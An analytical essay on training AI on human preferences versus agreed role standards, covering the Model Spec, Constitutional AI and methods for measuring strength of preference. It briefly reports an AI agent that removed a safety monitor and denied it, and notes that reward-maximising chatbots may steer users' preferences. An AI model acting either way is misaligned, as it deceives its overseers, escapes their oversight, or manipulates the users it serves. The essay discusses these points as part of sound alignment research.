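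Requiring that the person know all the facts does not avoid the problem. If those facts include what well-being is, a fully informed person who wants to benefit herself will prefer what is good for her. But Sarch points out that the theory is then uninformative, because to say what she would prefer, we would already need to know what is good for her.

Bernheim and Rangel's method relies on a similar judgment at an earlier stage. They set aside features of a situation that affect people's choices but are "not taken as relevant" to their welfare. The wording of a doctor's statistics seems to be such a feature, whereas rain is relevant to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Most cases are as easy as these two, but somebody still has to judge which features are relevant, and observing more choices does not show this.

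Sugden and Ben McQuillin conclude that complete information and unlimited cognition are "inescapably normative" concepts. Fumagalli largely agrees that reconstructing informed preferences involves value judgments, which he attributes to the concept of welfare being partly evaluative on any theory. This is a fair answer to critics whose own theories also need such judgments, but it is less helpful to economists who turned to preferences to avoid making them. Those economists can minimise their judgments by correcting only the factual errors that people would themselves admit to, but then they must accept the labourer's contentment and the teenagers' wish for the cream.

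## The case for training on agreed standards instead of preferences

In the hardest cases for the preference-satisfaction view, the person's reason for the preference is what matters. The woman who knowingly drinks arsenic acts from duty, the labourer has given up on owning land, and the teenagers are ashamed of their skin. A preference ordering does not record these reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are therefore the wrong starting point for training AI, since people form them from reasons and values. They would instead train each system on standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on.

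### How people arrive at a preference

On one account, a person makes a decision by evaluating the options on several criteria, weighing the criteria against one another, and then choosing. Someone picking a film might judge one funnier and the other more beautiful, decide that funny matters more after a long day, and choose the comedy. The ranking records only that the comedy came first. The same two judgments could lead to the other film on a day when beauty matters more.

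Philosophers call "better" a thin concept because it evaluates a thing without describing it. Honesty, humour and health are thick concepts. Calling advice honest praises it and tells you something about it. Thick concepts can take work to apply. To judge whether an answer was helpful, for example, you have to estimate what the person was trying to do and whether the answer got them closer.

### Four theses about preferences

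Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide the preference-based approach into four theses, and think most alignment research assumes at least two of them.

One assumption behind training on preferences is that people behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function. Formulas like Bradley and Terry's treat mistakes as random, but psychologists find that many are systematic. Choices alone can't distinguish mistakes from preferences, since someone who reliably chose what they liked least would look just like someone with the opposite tastes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a model in which mistakes result from limited time and attention, so a choice made after long thought counts for more.

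According to the second thesis, rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design AI systems to that standard. Its defenders argue that anyone who violates the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions can be led through a series of trades into a guaranteed loss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an agent with gaps in its ranking can avoid that loss by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. They also object that expected utility theory constrains how preferences fit together but gives no guidance on which preferences are worth having.

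The third thesis is that aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences. But preferences change as people learn, reflect, adapt to hardship or come under pressure from others, so somebody has to decide which preferences count. An AI may also gain by influencing those preferences. For example, a chatbot that maximises its total reward over many conversations has an incentive to steer the user towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

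The fourth extends this to many people, whose combined preferences the AI should satisfy. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The developer learns how many users would enjoy the model, but not whether it would be fair to the writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. They also doubt that any company or government able to build an AI that served all of humanity impartially would have an incentive to do so.

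A developer can train on comparisons without accepting all four theses. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons only to communicate an objective. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward for narrow tasks where people can readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework. With homework, it is usually clear how much extra length a correct answer justifies.

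### The standards of a role

We judge accountants by more than whether they do what their clients want. A good accountant follows the client's wishes on many things but won't falsify the books, and people who have never hired an accountant rely on that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to judge AI systems similarly. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose chatbot should meet the ideal of a good assistant.

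They sketch that ideal. A good assistant knows that it may be wrong about what someone wants, and doesn't assume that a preference from one setting holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It considers the values behind a request, which can matter more than the request itself, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may try to talk an angry user out of doing harm, and may refuse to help.

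The assistant still has to learn what each user prefers to know how to help that person, but the standard determines what counts as helping.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the people affected should negotiate these standards. This makes their view a form of contractualism, which justifies rules by the agreement of the people who live under them. They see practical advantages in this approach because companies and governments that mostly pursue their own interests can still gain from common rules, and because the public can debate a few principles more easily than the details of a training run.

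### A tutor asked for finished homework

Suppose a student asks a tutoring chatbot to do maths problems due in the morning. The chatbot could write out the solutions, refuse, or explain the method using a similar problem. The student would most like the solutions, then the explanation, then a refusal. A good tutor would give the explanation, because a tutor's job is to help students solve problems themselves.

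Informed preferences don't always favor the explanation over the solutions. Many students would probably choose the explanation if they thought about it, because they want to pass the exam. But suppose this student needs the course to graduate, will never use the subject again, knows exactly what she would miss, and wants the evening to prepare for a job interview. She would still prefer the solutions, and she may well be better off with them, so even a model trained for her long-term well-being might provide them.

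The tutor's standard still rules out doing the student's homework for her, because of the effect on other people. The teacher sets homework to find out what the class has understood, and the other students' grades mean less if some students submit a chatbot's work. The standard therefore depends on more than what the student wants or what is good for her.

The right response also depends on the user's role and situation. A teacher who asks for the same solutions to make an answer key should get them, and so should a parent checking work a child has already finished. The chatbot may have no way to know which of these people is typing.

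### What a reason adds to a ranking

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference ordering captures what someone chose but not why. A person who puts career ahead of relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. Such a model might record, for instance, that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or health because they want to be there for their children.

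The reason for a judgment shows how it should extend to new cases. Suppose two people both think the chatbot tutor should explain the method instead of writing out the solutions to a student's homework. One thinks the student will learn more, and the other thinks handing in the solutions would be cheating. Now a retired man working through a textbook for pleasure asks for the solution to a problem he has failed to solve three times. Nobody will grade him, so the person worried about cheating has no objection. The person who cares about learning might want the chatbot to try a hint first. Their rankings in the homework case were identical, so nobody could have predicted this disagreement from the rankings alone.

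A reward model trained on enough varied comparisons might learn the difference without anyone stating a reason. Edelman and colleagues answer that the possible comparisons are endless, so developers have to choose which ones to ask for, and they need some idea of what they are looking for to do that. To find out whether someone values integrity, you would ask about telling an unkind truth or keeping a promise under pressure, but you would only think of those questions if you already knew what integrity was.

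This is a good argument against the idea that collecting preferences requires no theory of value, but a weaker argument that reward models can't learn reasons. Developers usually build reward models from language models, which have already learned much about concepts like integrity from text, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. Stated reasons are probably most useful where comparisons are scarce, such as in rare or new situations.

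The weight given to each criterion can also change with the role. Suppose we score the solutions 3 for convenience and 0 for learning, and the explanation 1 for convenience and 3 for learning. A tutor might weight convenience at 0.2 and learning at 0.8, while someone making an answer key might reverse those weights.

| | Solutions | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 |
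| Answer key | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 |

The scores are the same in both rows, but the ranking is reversed. A developer who kept only the tutor's ranking would have to start again for the answer key, but one who kept the separate scores would only need new weights.

Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but leaves the content to the speaker. They want to limit what can count as a value or norm without dictating which values people hold. One limit would count something as a value only if it is part of living well, which would exclude mere means such as wealth. A norm might have to be one that a community follows or that helps people cooperate. A new value might have to improve on an old one by correcting an error or omission. For example, when honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the other person might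 explain when each should come first.

One working example is moral graph elicitation, a method developed by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible," but when asked to reflect, they talked about giving her a chance to consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation, and an algorithm used these judgments to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

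That is an encouraging result on a divisive subject, though Klingefjord also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*. The result shows that people accepted the procedure, but not that a model trained on the winning values would behave better, because the method didn't include using those values to write or select responses. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models in general as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

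### What developers have written down

Developers already use written standards, mostly in ordinary prose. In May 2024, OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). In October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

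OpenAI treats a person's instructions as usually the clearest signal of what they value, within firm boundaries. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets those boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. If the developer of a school's AI tutor has told it not to write out solutions, a student can't override that instruction by asking. The same student's request would carry much more weight with a general-purpose chatbot.

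The Spec also covers the gap between what people ask for and what they would want on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against both a model that only follows instructions literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't act as though the user had already decided against sending it. A general-purpose chatbot following this approach could remind the student that she has an exam coming up, then leave the decision to her.

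Preferences still have an important role in this standard. OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed rules about style so that style can adapt to what people like. The Spec is stricter about substance, where the model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear. A user's preference for a flattering answer is therefore not enough reason to give one.

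Anthropic calls its own document for its Claude models a constitution. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules for action, and the constitution as emphasising character and virtue. For a tutor, a rule might forbid giving solutions to graded work, while a description of character might call for someone who cares whether the student learns. It is easier to check whether a model has followed the rule, but the description gives more guidance about the retired man, whom the rule's writer may never have considered.

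### From a written standard to a training signal

A document has no effect on a model's behaviour unless the model reads it while answering or developers use it in training. In 2022, Anthropic researchers introduced one way to train on such a document, called Constitutional AI. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, a model writes a response, criticises it and revises it, and then trains on the revised versions. Under a standard for tutors, the model might first write out the full solutions, then criticise that draft for leaving the student nothing to do, and revise it to explain the solution method using a different problem. Training then makes responses like the revision more likely.

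Developers can also use the standard to compare responses. A person or a language model reads the standard, the prompt and two responses, and picks the response that meets the standard better. Developers can then fit a reward model as before, but the reward now estimates how well a response meets the standard instead of how much somebody likes it.

Suppose 80 percent of students pick the solutions when asked which response they would rather receive, and 90 percent of teachers pick the explanation when asked which is better tutoring. The students' choices give the solutions a reward $\log 4$ (about 1.39) higher than the explanation's, while the teachers' choices make it $\log 9$ (about 2.20) lower. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response and $\beta$ is 1, training on the students' comparisons produces a tutor that hands over the solutions 80 percent of the time, and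 training on the teachers' produces one that does so 10 percent of the time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers have been collecting judgments like the teachers' all along. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators, for instance, judged answers to other people's prompts rather than reporting which they would enjoy themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, and think it misleading to describe the result as alignment with human preferences. Developers could therefore carry out much of the proposal just by changing what they ask annotators and whom they ask.

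A standard doesn't remove the limits of ordinal information. Whitfill and Slocum's result applies to any ranking of answers to separate prompts, so the teachers' rankings don't show how much each prompt matters either.

A written standard can supply some of this missing information because its writers can state priorities outright, such as putting safety limits above any user's request. A single reward can't represent such an absolute priority exactly, but developers could discard responses that break a limit before comparing the rest. If the standard lists two values, such as harm minimisation and human agency, without weighting them, the judge has to choose the weights, which may never appear in the document.

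OpenAI is exploring new ways to teach its models the Spec's values and plans to share the results later. It acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so the document is better evidence of what OpenAI wants than of how its models behave.

### Who writes and interprets the standard

OpenAI writes the Model Spec, decides where the firm boundaries lie, and trains the models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) links the document to the hope that more people can "access, understand, and help shape" AI. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the company has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. But OpenAI can ignore the answers, so this falls well short of the negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind, and the Spec, although it is a standard for a role, is not yet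 an agreed one.

Training on preferences doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody also has to choose the annotators and write their instructions, usually out of public view. With a published standard, outsiders can hold the company to it. Constantin reports that, a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anyone who has read the five values can see that this violates honesty and transparency. It would be much harder to show that the agent had violated the preferences of anonymous annotators.

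Interpretation is a harder problem. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student asking a model instructed to "be helpful to users" for the answers to a take-home exam. Being helpful could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the concepts without the answers. A developer might add a line about supporting learning, then find that the model refuses to show the retired man a solution. Edelman and colleagues think such patches will keep having unpredictable effects as long as the standard is plain text, with nothing to define how its values relate to one another. They contrast this with law, which has precedents and procedures for interpretation.

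They count the Model Spec as plain text of this kind, which seems too harsh. The Spec has a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions, and worked examples that could serve as precedents. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases, which would limit their use as precedents.

### If people cannot agree

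People disagree about abortion, copyright and the purpose of homework, and may never settle on common standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this matters less than it seems to. When a system hardly affects anyone but its user, people who disagree can each have it follow their own standards. When it could seriously harm others, they have a strong interest in agreeing on at least minimal safety standards. Developers can also rely on what people would agree to if they negotiated, without holding actual negotiations. Agreeing on some principles should also be easier than agreeing on a single way to weigh everyone's preferences.

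The last point is plausible, but principles are often easy to agree on because they are vague. Edelman and colleagues cite an exercise in which members of the public helped write principles for a model, including "The AI should be fun". Few people would object to that, but it is hard to say what it requires when a user has just been bereaved. More people are likely to oppose principles that settle such cases more precisely.

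Hypothetical agreement shares a difficulty with informed preferences. Somebody has to work out what people would accept under suitable conditions, and the answer depends on the conditions. Parents, teachers and students might agree on one rule for tutoring chatbots if each had a veto and on a different one if the majority decided. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require the agreement to be fair, but leave open whether fairness means that everyone gains from a fair starting point or that nobody could reasonably reject the result.

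### Preferences among standards

A critic could say that training on agreed standards still relies on preferences, only about standards instead of responses. If those affected choose the standard, their choice presumably reflects what they prefer. In the version where everyone has to gain from the agreement, negotiators need to know how each person ranks the possible standards. Even in moral graph elicitation, participants make pairwise comparisons, though they compare values.

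Asking people about rules instead of single responses can still change the answer. The student who wants the solutions tonight may support a rule that tutoring chatbots don't write out graded homework, because she doesn't want to compete with classmates who have theirs done for them. Her preferences are consistent, since one concerns a single response and the other concerns a rule for everybody. A developer who collects only comparisons of responses will never learn about the second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept the critic's point to this extent, since they regard preferences as useful information about people's values and object only to making them the target of training.

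Adaptation is a more serious problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that many social norms are oppressive, and a role can have standards that mainly serve the powerful, as the standards for a good servant once did. Requiring agreement is supposed to prevent this, but people who have adapted to bad conditions may agree to bad terms. The contented labourer might accept a standard under which a farm-management system always favours the landowner.

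A person may have good reason to reject a standard even if he never would. Asking whether he could reasonably reject it avoids this difficulty, but it requires a judgment about which reasons are good, so his actual agreement no longer settles the matter. Someone who turned to agreement to avoid making such judgments for other people would have to make one here.

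## Whether strength of preference can be inferred from choices or asked for

The proofs that rankings leave the objective undetermined assume that annotators always choose consistently, which real annotators don't. If they are less consistent when less is at stake, their inconsistency measures the strength of their preferences, and ordinary comparison data already shows how to trade off tablecloths against medicines.

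### Reading strength off frequencies

Suppose annotators compare the answers many times. They choose A, the clear cleaning advice, over the rambling B 60 percent of the time, and D, the correct warning about the medicines, over E 90 percent of the time. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in reward gives

$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is how often $y_1$ wins. A frequency of 60 percent becomes a difference of $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41, and 90 percent becomes $\log 9$, or about 2.20. The warning is then worth more than five times as much as the clearer cleaning advice, so the developer should build BD rather than AE.

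Psychologists have long observed the pattern behind this inference. *Beyond choice* (Butler, Isoni and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble with a two-thirds chance of winning some number of cents and a one-third chance of losing five. One participant saw each prize 14 times. He never accepted when the prize was 7 cents, always accepted when it was 16, and in between accepted more often as the prize grew. A natural explanation is that he sensed the difference in value between accepting and declining with some random error, which could easily reverse a small difference but not a large one.

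The same participant would presumably also have accepted 14 times out of 14 if the prize had been $16, so his choices could not have shown how much more he wanted the $16. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 5 means that the worse answer wins about once in 150 comparisons, and a difference of 10 means about once in 22,000, so telling the two apart takes many comparisons.

### Easy choices and important ones

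Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which the inference fails badly. In one pair, the answers differ only in an obvious spelling mistake. In another, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Annotators choose the better answer nearly every time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

An experiment by Butler and colleagues shows how easily choice counts can misrepresent strength of preference. They had 138 people choose between lotteries and mark on a slider how much better they thought their choice was. One pair offered a 15 percent chance of £16 or a 15 percent chance of £15. Of 68 participants, 67 preferred the £16 lottery, but 39 of them rated it only "slightly better". In another pair, one lottery gave an even chance of £25 or £12, and the other gave a 90 percent chance of £25 and otherwise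 nothing. Participants split 42 to 22, and 44 of the 64 rated their choice as more than slightly better. A Bradley-Terry fit to these counts gives a difference of 4.2 for the first pair and only 0.65 for the second, because participants disagreed about which lottery in the second pair was better, even though more of them rated their choice as more than slightly better.

A difference can also be important but hard to see. If two answers differ only in one digit of a dose, annotators who miss the error will choose each about half the time, and the fitted difference will be close to zero. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations express stable preferences, some express weak ones that depend on context, and some come from people who had no preference. It adds that the field has no tools yet for telling which is which. An even split could therefore mean that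 the answers are equally good, that annotators disagree, or that they could not tell which was better.

### One comparison per pair

Estimating how often one response is preferred to another requires repeated comparisons, but preference datasets typically compare each pair of responses only once. A single win is consistent with a frequency of 60, 90 or 99.9 percent. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to that win alone doesn't help, because the loss $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ keeps falling as the gap between the winner's reward $r_w$ and the loser's reward $r_l$ grows, so no finite gap fits best.

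In practice, the reward model learns from many pairs and tends to give similar answers similar rewards. If it treats a thousand warnings about drug interactions as alike, and 900 of them won their comparisons, it will learn a reward difference near 2.20 for all of them. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that standard training relies entirely on such generalisation to learn strength of preference. This probably works reasonably well for common kinds of improvement, but for rare ones the inferred strength depends heavily on which other pairs the model treats as similar.

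### The link between noise and strength

Even with unlimited repetition, the frequency of a choice would not depend on strength of preference alone, because people differ in how reliably they choose what they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists expertise, attention and consistency among the differences between annotators. We can represent consistency by a multiplier $c$, so that the probability of choosing $y_1$ is $\sigma\big(c\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)]\big)$. With a reward difference of 2.20, an annotator chooses the preferred response 90 percent of the time if $c$ is 1, but 75 percent if $c$ is 0.5. Hurried annotators choose less consistently, so their preferences look weaker than they are.

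If $c$ is the same for every comparison, it only changes the unit of reward. But $c$ may vary between prompts, for example if annotators judge cleaning advice more reliably than medical advice. The frequencies then determine only the product of $c$ and the reward difference, so each prompt again has its own unknown scale, the problem the frequencies were supposed to solve.

Butler and colleagues' data suggest that the scale does vary. They had people choose between gambles and sure sums of money. When the sure sum fell from £8 to £4, the share of people who preferred a 90 percent chance of £10 rose from 30 to 84 percent, while the share who preferred a 25 percent chance of £40 rose only from 28 to 56 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both increases measure how much better £8 is than £4, but the first gives a difference of about 2.5 and the second about 1.2. These are shares of people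 rather than one person's repeated choices, but developers also fit reward models to the pooled choices of many people. Butler and colleagues think people respond more sharply to changes in the sure sum when the gamble is similar to it, as a 90 percent chance of £10 is.

In *Time Will Tell*, the economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without assumptions about how the noise is distributed. They show that data on how long people take to choose can replace those assumptions, provided the data meet a certain condition.

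Zhao and colleagues prove that noise may be of little use even when it follows a Bradley-Terry model. In the usual version, the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to $e^{r}$. They consider a version with linear scores, in which it is proportional to the utility itself:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{u(y_1)}{u(y_1) + u(y_2)}.$$

A frequency of 60 percent now means that A is worth 1.5 times as much as B, and 90 percent means that D is worth nine times as much as E. These ratios don't determine which model is better. If A and B are worth 3 and 2, and D and E are worth 0.9 and 0.1, then AE is worth 3.1 and BD is worth 2.9. If D and E are instead worth 90 and 10, the frequencies are the same, but AE is worth 13 and BD is worth 92.

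A developer can't tell from the comparisons which version is right, because setting $r = \log u$ turns one formula into the other and both fit the data equally well. A developer who wrongly assumed the usual version would still get a perfect fit, but would then train the model to maximise the average logarithm of utility rather than average utility, which can favour a different model.

Zhao and colleagues show that with linear scores, for any given method, there is some utility function for which the best achievable average utility is at least on the order of $m$ times what the method achieves, where $m$ is the number of strategies. Suppose a model must use one of ten strategies for every prompt, and the prompts fall into ten equal groups. In each group, a different strategy is a thousand times as good as any other. Annotators choose the best strategy about 99.9 percent of the time, however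 much the group matters. A method that learns from these frequencies must give at least one strategy a probability of 10 percent or less. If that strategy's group is the only one that matters much, the method achieves about a tenth of the best achievable average utility.

Although the method has more information, this bound is larger than the $\sqrt{m}$ bound for error-free rankings because the proof allows some prompts to matter much more than others. Both bounds describe the worst case. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge earlier research in which training finds the best model, but that research assumes the usual version of the formula.

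### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how strong their preferences were instead of inferring it from their choices. The five annotators were undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, paid about $15 an hour. The dataset covers more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's comparison data and from Chatbot Arena. For each pair, an annotator chose the better response and stated the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. The annotators reported that this took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing alone.

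The reward model then learns to reproduce the amounts. If $w$ is what an annotator would pay to replace $y$ with $y'$, training minimises the average of

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2.$$

If the clearer cleaning advice is worth $1 and the warning about the medicines is worth $50, the model learns differences of 1 and 50, and BD comes out ahead. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method always finds the best feasible model if it has accurate amounts for every prompt and response and an extra dollar is always worth the same. They also changed DPO in the same way to produce cardinal DPO, which fits stated amounts instead of wins.

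The values look sensible in the examples given. In one pair with a high value, one response explained common data structures and the other was only a spreadsheet error message. Both responses in a pair with a low value correctly explained what a nuclear family is, but one was more formal and informative.

On pairs kept out of training, cardinal DPO predicted the stated amounts with 55.92 percent less squared error than ordinary DPO. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that the amounts contain information that the Bradley-Terry model misses. That is probably true, but the comparison favours cardinal DPO, which was trained to minimise squared error on such amounts. Even if the amounts were pure noise, a model trained on them would learn to predict values near their average, while ordinary DPO might have a larger error because it predicted large differences. A fairer test would measure how well each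 model's predicted differences correlate with the stated amounts.

They also found that the amounts cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would, and count this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This evidence is weak, because the model makes an assumption about the errors people make on a given pair but doesn't restrict how many pairs in a dataset have large or small differences.

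### Whether the amounts improve training

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Cardinal DPO avoided the model the annotator liked less in 90.27 percent of the 401 cases, compared with 83.29 percent for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that the annotator was indifferent in 12 of these, cardinal DPO was right in 32, and ordinary DPO in 4.

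This is good evidence that stated strengths help to choose between models. The size of the gain is less certain, because Whitfill and Slocum tried several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising. The annotators had also given amounts for the same prompts and may have tried to be consistent with them. Ordinary DPO learned only from a win or a loss for each prompt, so it had almost no information about strength. The experiment therefore doesn't compare stated strengths with strengths inferred from repeated choices.

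In their second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum simulated the annotators. An existing reward model supplied the "true" value of each response, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on either the exact differences or only their signs. Training on the differences led to 50 percent higher average reward and got further in 2,000 steps than training on the signs did in 14,000. The advantage came mostly from pairs with medium or large differences. The experiment shows how much accurate strengths would help, but it didn't test whether people can supply them.

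In the third experiment, the researchers trained the same language model on the amounts from the five annotators. Most of the measures in the table show whether the trained model ranks pairs of responses as the annotators did.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
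| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO did better on pairs that mattered more and worse on style, as expected of a method that trades small improvements for large ones. But the style scores, 66.7 and 55.6 percent, equal six and five out of nine, so the difference could come from as few as nine pairs. Both methods ranked the full set of pairs hardly better than chance. On Arena-Hard, cardinal DPO won about 55 percent more often than the other method, but it still lost to GPT-4 about 94 percent of the time.

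The results also varied greatly with the penalty strength $\beta$, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, cardinal DPO ranked 65 percent of pairs correctly and ordinary DPO 50 percent. At 0.25, both fell to 34 percent, well below chance. Cardinal DPO did at least as well as ordinary DPO at every setting when Whitfill and Slocum counted all pairs, and better when they weighted the pairs by amount, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

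### Money as a measure of strength

The annotators stated what they would pay but did not have to pay it. Whitfill and Slocum cite *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, as evidence that stated and actual payments are not very different. That meta-analysis pooled 83 results from 28 studies and found that stated amounts were 1.35 times the actual ones at the median and 2.60 times on average. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found a smaller average overstatement of 21 percent. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* gives pooled estimates of 1.79 and 2.37 times the actual amounts, with large differences between studies.

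Murphy and colleagues found that the factor by which people exaggerate grows with the amount they state. This matters because only a constant factor would leave the ratios between amounts unchanged. In their simplest model, people who say $10 would pay about $10, while people who say $32.50 would pay about half of that. An annotator who states $10 for better cleaning advice and $32.50 for the medical warning seems to value the warning 3.25 times as much, but would pay only about 1.6 times as much for it. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more exaggeration for more valuable products. The bias may be small if annotators mostly state a few dollars, but it would distort the comparisons between trivial and serious improvements that the method is meant to get right.

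The proof also assumes that utility is linear in money, so a $50 improvement is worth exactly fifty $1 improvements. This is reasonable for small sums but much less so for an answer that might save a life, because what people can pay depends on what they have. A student with $200 in the bank and a wealthy engineer might care equally about avoiding a poisoning, but the engineer can offer far more.

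Whitfill and Slocum adjust for differences between annotators by dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, a measure of how widely they vary. If the engineer's amounts are all ten times the student's, this makes the two sets equal. But it also removes differences that should remain. Suppose one annotator receives mostly medical prompts and typically states amounts around $20, while another receives mostly questions of style and typically states amounts around $2. After rescaling, a typical medical improvement counts about as much as a typical improvement in style. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would largely prevent this if each annotator sees enough of them.

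For some of the labels, annotators gave one reference improvement a value of 1 and rated the others relative to it instead of in money, which removes the effect of wealth. With both kinds of label, the annotators valued answers to other people's questions. On a small set of pairs that several annotators labelled, they agreed about 67 percent of the time.

Economists' attempts to measure strength of preference in money have had mixed results. In *On the Measurement of Strength of Preference in Units of Money*, Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2014) refined their questions extensively, but the amounts people gave were still biased upwards compared with their later choices. A slider for reporting strength worked better. Participants tended to report a stronger preference when the better lottery had a larger advantage, even across groups who saw different lotteries. But people seemed to confuse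 strength with confidence. Of the 1,359 times someone moved the slider all the way to the end, 883 were for pairs in which one lottery was plainly better, sometimes by very little. Asking about strength can therefore reproduce the confusion between easy choices and important ones, although Butler and colleagues report that explaining the distinction with an example helps.

### Ranking strengths instead of measuring them

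Developers can also ask annotators for a rough grade instead of an amount, such as whether one response is "slightly" or "clearly" better. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* argues that reducing such labels to wins and losses discards useful information. Whitfill and Slocum object that the points on a rating scale have no fixed size, since a rating of 5 need not mean five times as much as a rating of 1. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) addresses this kind of difficulty by estimating the sizes from the data instead of setting them by hand, and reports results that match or beat those of earlier methods on chat, reasoning and safety tasks.

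ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, needs only a ranking of preferences by strength. The ranking can be based on any signal that tends to rise or fall with strength, such as response time, agreement among annotators, or stated strength. Because some people choose faster than others, the method compares signals only within groups where they are likely to mean the same thing, such as one annotator's choices.

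Suppose an annotator takes 1.2 seconds to choose D over E and 2.3 seconds to choose A over B. ResponseRank takes the faster choice to be the stronger preference. Write $g_1$ for the difference in reward between D and E, and $g_2$ for the difference between A and B. Training raises the value of

$$\frac{e^{g_1}}{e^{g_1} + e^{g_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{g_2}}{e^{g_2} + 1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison whose reward difference is zero. Including it pushes both differences above zero, and the order pushes $g_1$ above $g_2$. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

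Pareto suggested that people can rank transitions between options, which is the same kind of information. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, such rankings are enough to determine utility up to a choice of zero and unit. ResponseRank can therefore recover exchange rates between prompts without anyone stating a number, if the signal tracks strength of preference.

In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of a Bradley-Terry fit while using only 61 to 83 percent as much data, and it recovered differences in utility better. It performed much worse when the response times were shuffled, so the improvement came from the information they carried. But Kaufmann and colleagues generated the response times from the utilities, which guarantees a link between the two that may not exist in real data.

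The next experiment used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of responses, with four annotations per pair. When agreement among the four annotators was the signal of strength, reward models scored 3.0 percentage points higher than a Bradley-Terry fit on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models. They also matched the Bradley-Terry score with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Stated strength added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times did not help, perhaps because they included the time workers spent on other ratings and written reasons.

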